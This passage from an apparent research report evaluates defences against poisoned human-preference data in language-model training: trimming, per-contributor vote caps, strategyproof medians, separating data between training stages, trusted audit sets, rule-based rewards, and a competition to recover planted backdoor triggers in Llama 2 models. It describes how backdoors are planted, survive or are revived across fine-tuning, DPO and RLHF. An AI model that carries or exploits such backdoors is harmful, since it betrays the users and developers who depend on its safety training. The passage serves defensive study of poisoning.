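With 5% of labels flipped, the defence moved the model further from clean training than the attack did. Most of the poisoning experiments in the previous section used 5% or less. But those attacks usually relied on a trigger, and none of the tests of trimming included one. A small average distance from clean training on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

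The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flipped labels, but setting K too high wastes honest data. When the researchers assumed 48,000 flips in a clean dataset, Trim-K ended at a distance of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. In another test, 20% of the labels were false, and the researchers assumed shares from 0% to 32%. The regularised versions always beat ordinary DPO, even at 0%, when they trimmed nothing. Without regularisation, a higher K generally made the results worse, and on the Anthropic data the distance rose from 0.082 to 0.110.

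Trimming also helped a small neural network placed on top of fixed features, but again only with regularisation. The researchers didn't train a complete language model.

### Limiting what one contributor can do

If a dataset records who supplied each label, its users can apply defences that target individual contributors. The simplest is to cap the number of votes kept from each person. In the earlier estimate for Arena's 140,000-vote release, 11 busy voters could supply 700 false votes. With a cap of ten votes per person, an attacker would need 70 accounts to supply that many. In the log that Chen and colleagues analysed, the same cap would also discard nearly a fifth of the votes, because a few busy voters cast so many of them.

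Trust weights give more influence to people whose labels look reliable. The user filters described earlier, which apply a similar idea, helped a lot against most simulated trolls but only slightly on real feedback to BlenderBot 3.

Another approach is to remove the benefit of lying. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five people say how long they want answers to be, on an open-ended scale, and their true preferences are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the last person claims to want 23, the mean rises to 8, which is what they want, but the median stays at 5.

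Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that one strategic person among k contributors can substantially skew the trained model. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible policy. With thousands of volunteers, such a guarantee would be of very little use.

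Their alternative, a "pessimistic median" algorithm, is only approximately strategyproof. The policy it learns approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough. The result is theoretical, but it accounts for strategic contributors, which is unusual among these defences.

Volunteer data fit the method poorly. Two or three votes are too few to learn much about one Arena visitor's preferences. A median also stops protecting the result once one attacker controls more than half of the accounts, so it needs a defence against Sybil attacks. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor also has a different aim from someone who exaggerates a real preference.

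Many open datasets don't record who gave each rating, which these methods need. OpenAssistant's files give each message an anonymous author code but include only the merged rankings, so a user can remove everything one person wrote but not that person's rankings. The first Arena release, with 33,000 conversations, has an anonymous code for each voter, but the 55,000-vote set has none. The 140,000-vote release groups votes by session, so it doesn't link one person's votes across separate visits. Anthropic's HH files don't identify the crowdworkers. For most of these datasets, only the original collectors could cap or weight individual raters.

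### Keeping the data for different stages apart

Developers often use the same preference data twice, fine-tuning the chatbot on the chosen answers and training the reward model on the comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the data for each step from a different source, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model.

To test this, the researchers asked poisoned chatbots to write several answers to each prompt, then let a clean reward model pick the best. After fine-tuning, and after the first round of further training, the clean model picked few answers that mentioned the attacker's subject, although the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model picked such answers often only when most of the available answers mentioned the subject. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on the clean model's choices, so they measured what would enter the next round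 of training, not how the finished chatbot would behave.

The amount of protection probably varies between datasets. In nearly all successful attacks, the reward model scored the planted answer above the original good one at least 82.8% of the time. Clean reward models did so 22% of the time on the Anthropic data but 65% on the Stanford data, so the gap between attacked and clean models is much smaller on the Stanford data.

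The earlier results from Sanderson and colleagues support separation, except when both stages are poisoned. In a longer sequence, they put a clean round of DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and RLHF with a poisoned reward model. The clean round largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. But when they planted a backdoor during the DPO round, it survived into RLHF.

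A developer who fine-tunes on OpenAssistant's replies would therefore benefit from taking comparisons from a different source, though an attacker who knows this can still contribute to both.

### A small trusted set

Trusted labels are expensive, but a developer may need only a few thousand. The developer can use them to train a clean reward model or to help choose ε or K. The labels can also reveal problems in a large dataset, but only widespread ones.

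Suppose trusted raters rejudge a random sample of pairs, and they normally disagree with honest labels 27% of the time. If an attacker has flipped 5% of the labels at random, the disagreement rises to 29.3%. A developer would need about 1,500 repeated judgments to detect that difference, even if it knew the exact rate of honest disagreement. If the attacker had flipped 0.5%, the developer would need about 150,000, which is more than many preference datasets contain. A small set of trusted judgments is therefore more useful for training a separate reward model than for auditing a dataset.

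### Rewards that need no opinions

Developers can do without preference data for some tasks, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, a rule scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that training with rule-based rewards is essentially immune to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. This protection would disappear if the developer instead scored the answers with a reward model trained on volunteer votes. Sanderson and colleagues also cite work in which attackers poisoned GRPO when many untrusted computers generated the answers. Rule-based rewards also don't protect against false examples in the fine-tuning data, and they can't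 be used to judge which of two cover letters is better, because no program can decide that.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If poison gets through, a developer may still be able to find it in the trained model. In a 2024 competition, contestants searched five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different backdoor. For each model, they had to find a short piece of text that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). A clean reward model measured the harm.

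The organisers received 12 valid entries. Summed over the five models, the average safety scores were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team reached −33.4, or 91% of the planted triggers' effect, and the next two reached 84% and 65%. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

The best two entries compared the models with one another. Training on a trigger changes a model's internal representation of the trigger's word fragments more than usual, so the winning team looked for the fragments whose representations differed most between models. This reduced about 32,000 candidates to between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. The third team used a search that repeatedly altered and combined its best guesses, without comparing models.

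Several conditions made the task easier than it would be in practice. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr found sufficient. Contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, and the organisers gave them hints about the triggers. Contestants also had several versions of the model with different poison, which a real developer seldom has. The competition included no clean models, so it couldn't measure how often a detection method raises false alarms. False alarms are a concern because finding a phrase that disables a model's safety training doesn't prove that someone planted it. For one model, the winning team found text that caused more harm than the planted trigger and shared no fragments with it.

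The attackers did not try to hide their triggers from these methods. A backdoor triggered by an angry tone, as in Dutta and colleagues' work, has no single phrase to find.

### Results for each defence

| Defence | Threat tested | Result | Tested against an attacker who knew of it | Needs contributor identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter using a trusted reward model | Planted praise and criticism | Estimated fall from 4.6 to 3.3, or 1.0 to 0.8, planted pairs per 100 honest ones | No | No |
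| SAFER filter | Ordinary noise | Safety score up by 1.6 to 1.9 points at best | No | No |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 30% flips | Distance from clean model falls from 0.041 to 0.010 for random flips, rises from 0.289 to 1.079 for targeted ones | No | No |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 30% targeted flips | Distance falls from 0.289 to 0.118, mostly through regularisation | In theory only | No |
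| Cap on votes per person | None | Calculation only: 70 accounts needed instead of 11 | No | Yes |
| Trust weights and user filters | Simulated trolls, real feedback | Large gain in simulation, 1.3 points on real feedback | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic median | Strategic raters | Approximately strategyproof | In theory only | Yes |
| Separate data for each stage | Poisoned fine-tuning | Backdoor dormant if preference data are clean, revived if both are poisoned | Partly, through poisoning of both stages | No |
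| Small trusted set used as an audit | None | Calculation only: about 1,500 judgments to notice 5% random flips | No | No |
| Checkable rewards | None | No preference labels left to poison, on checkable tasks only | No | No |
| Search for backdoors | Five backdoors with 25% poisoned data | Best team reproduced 91% of the triggers' effect | No | No |
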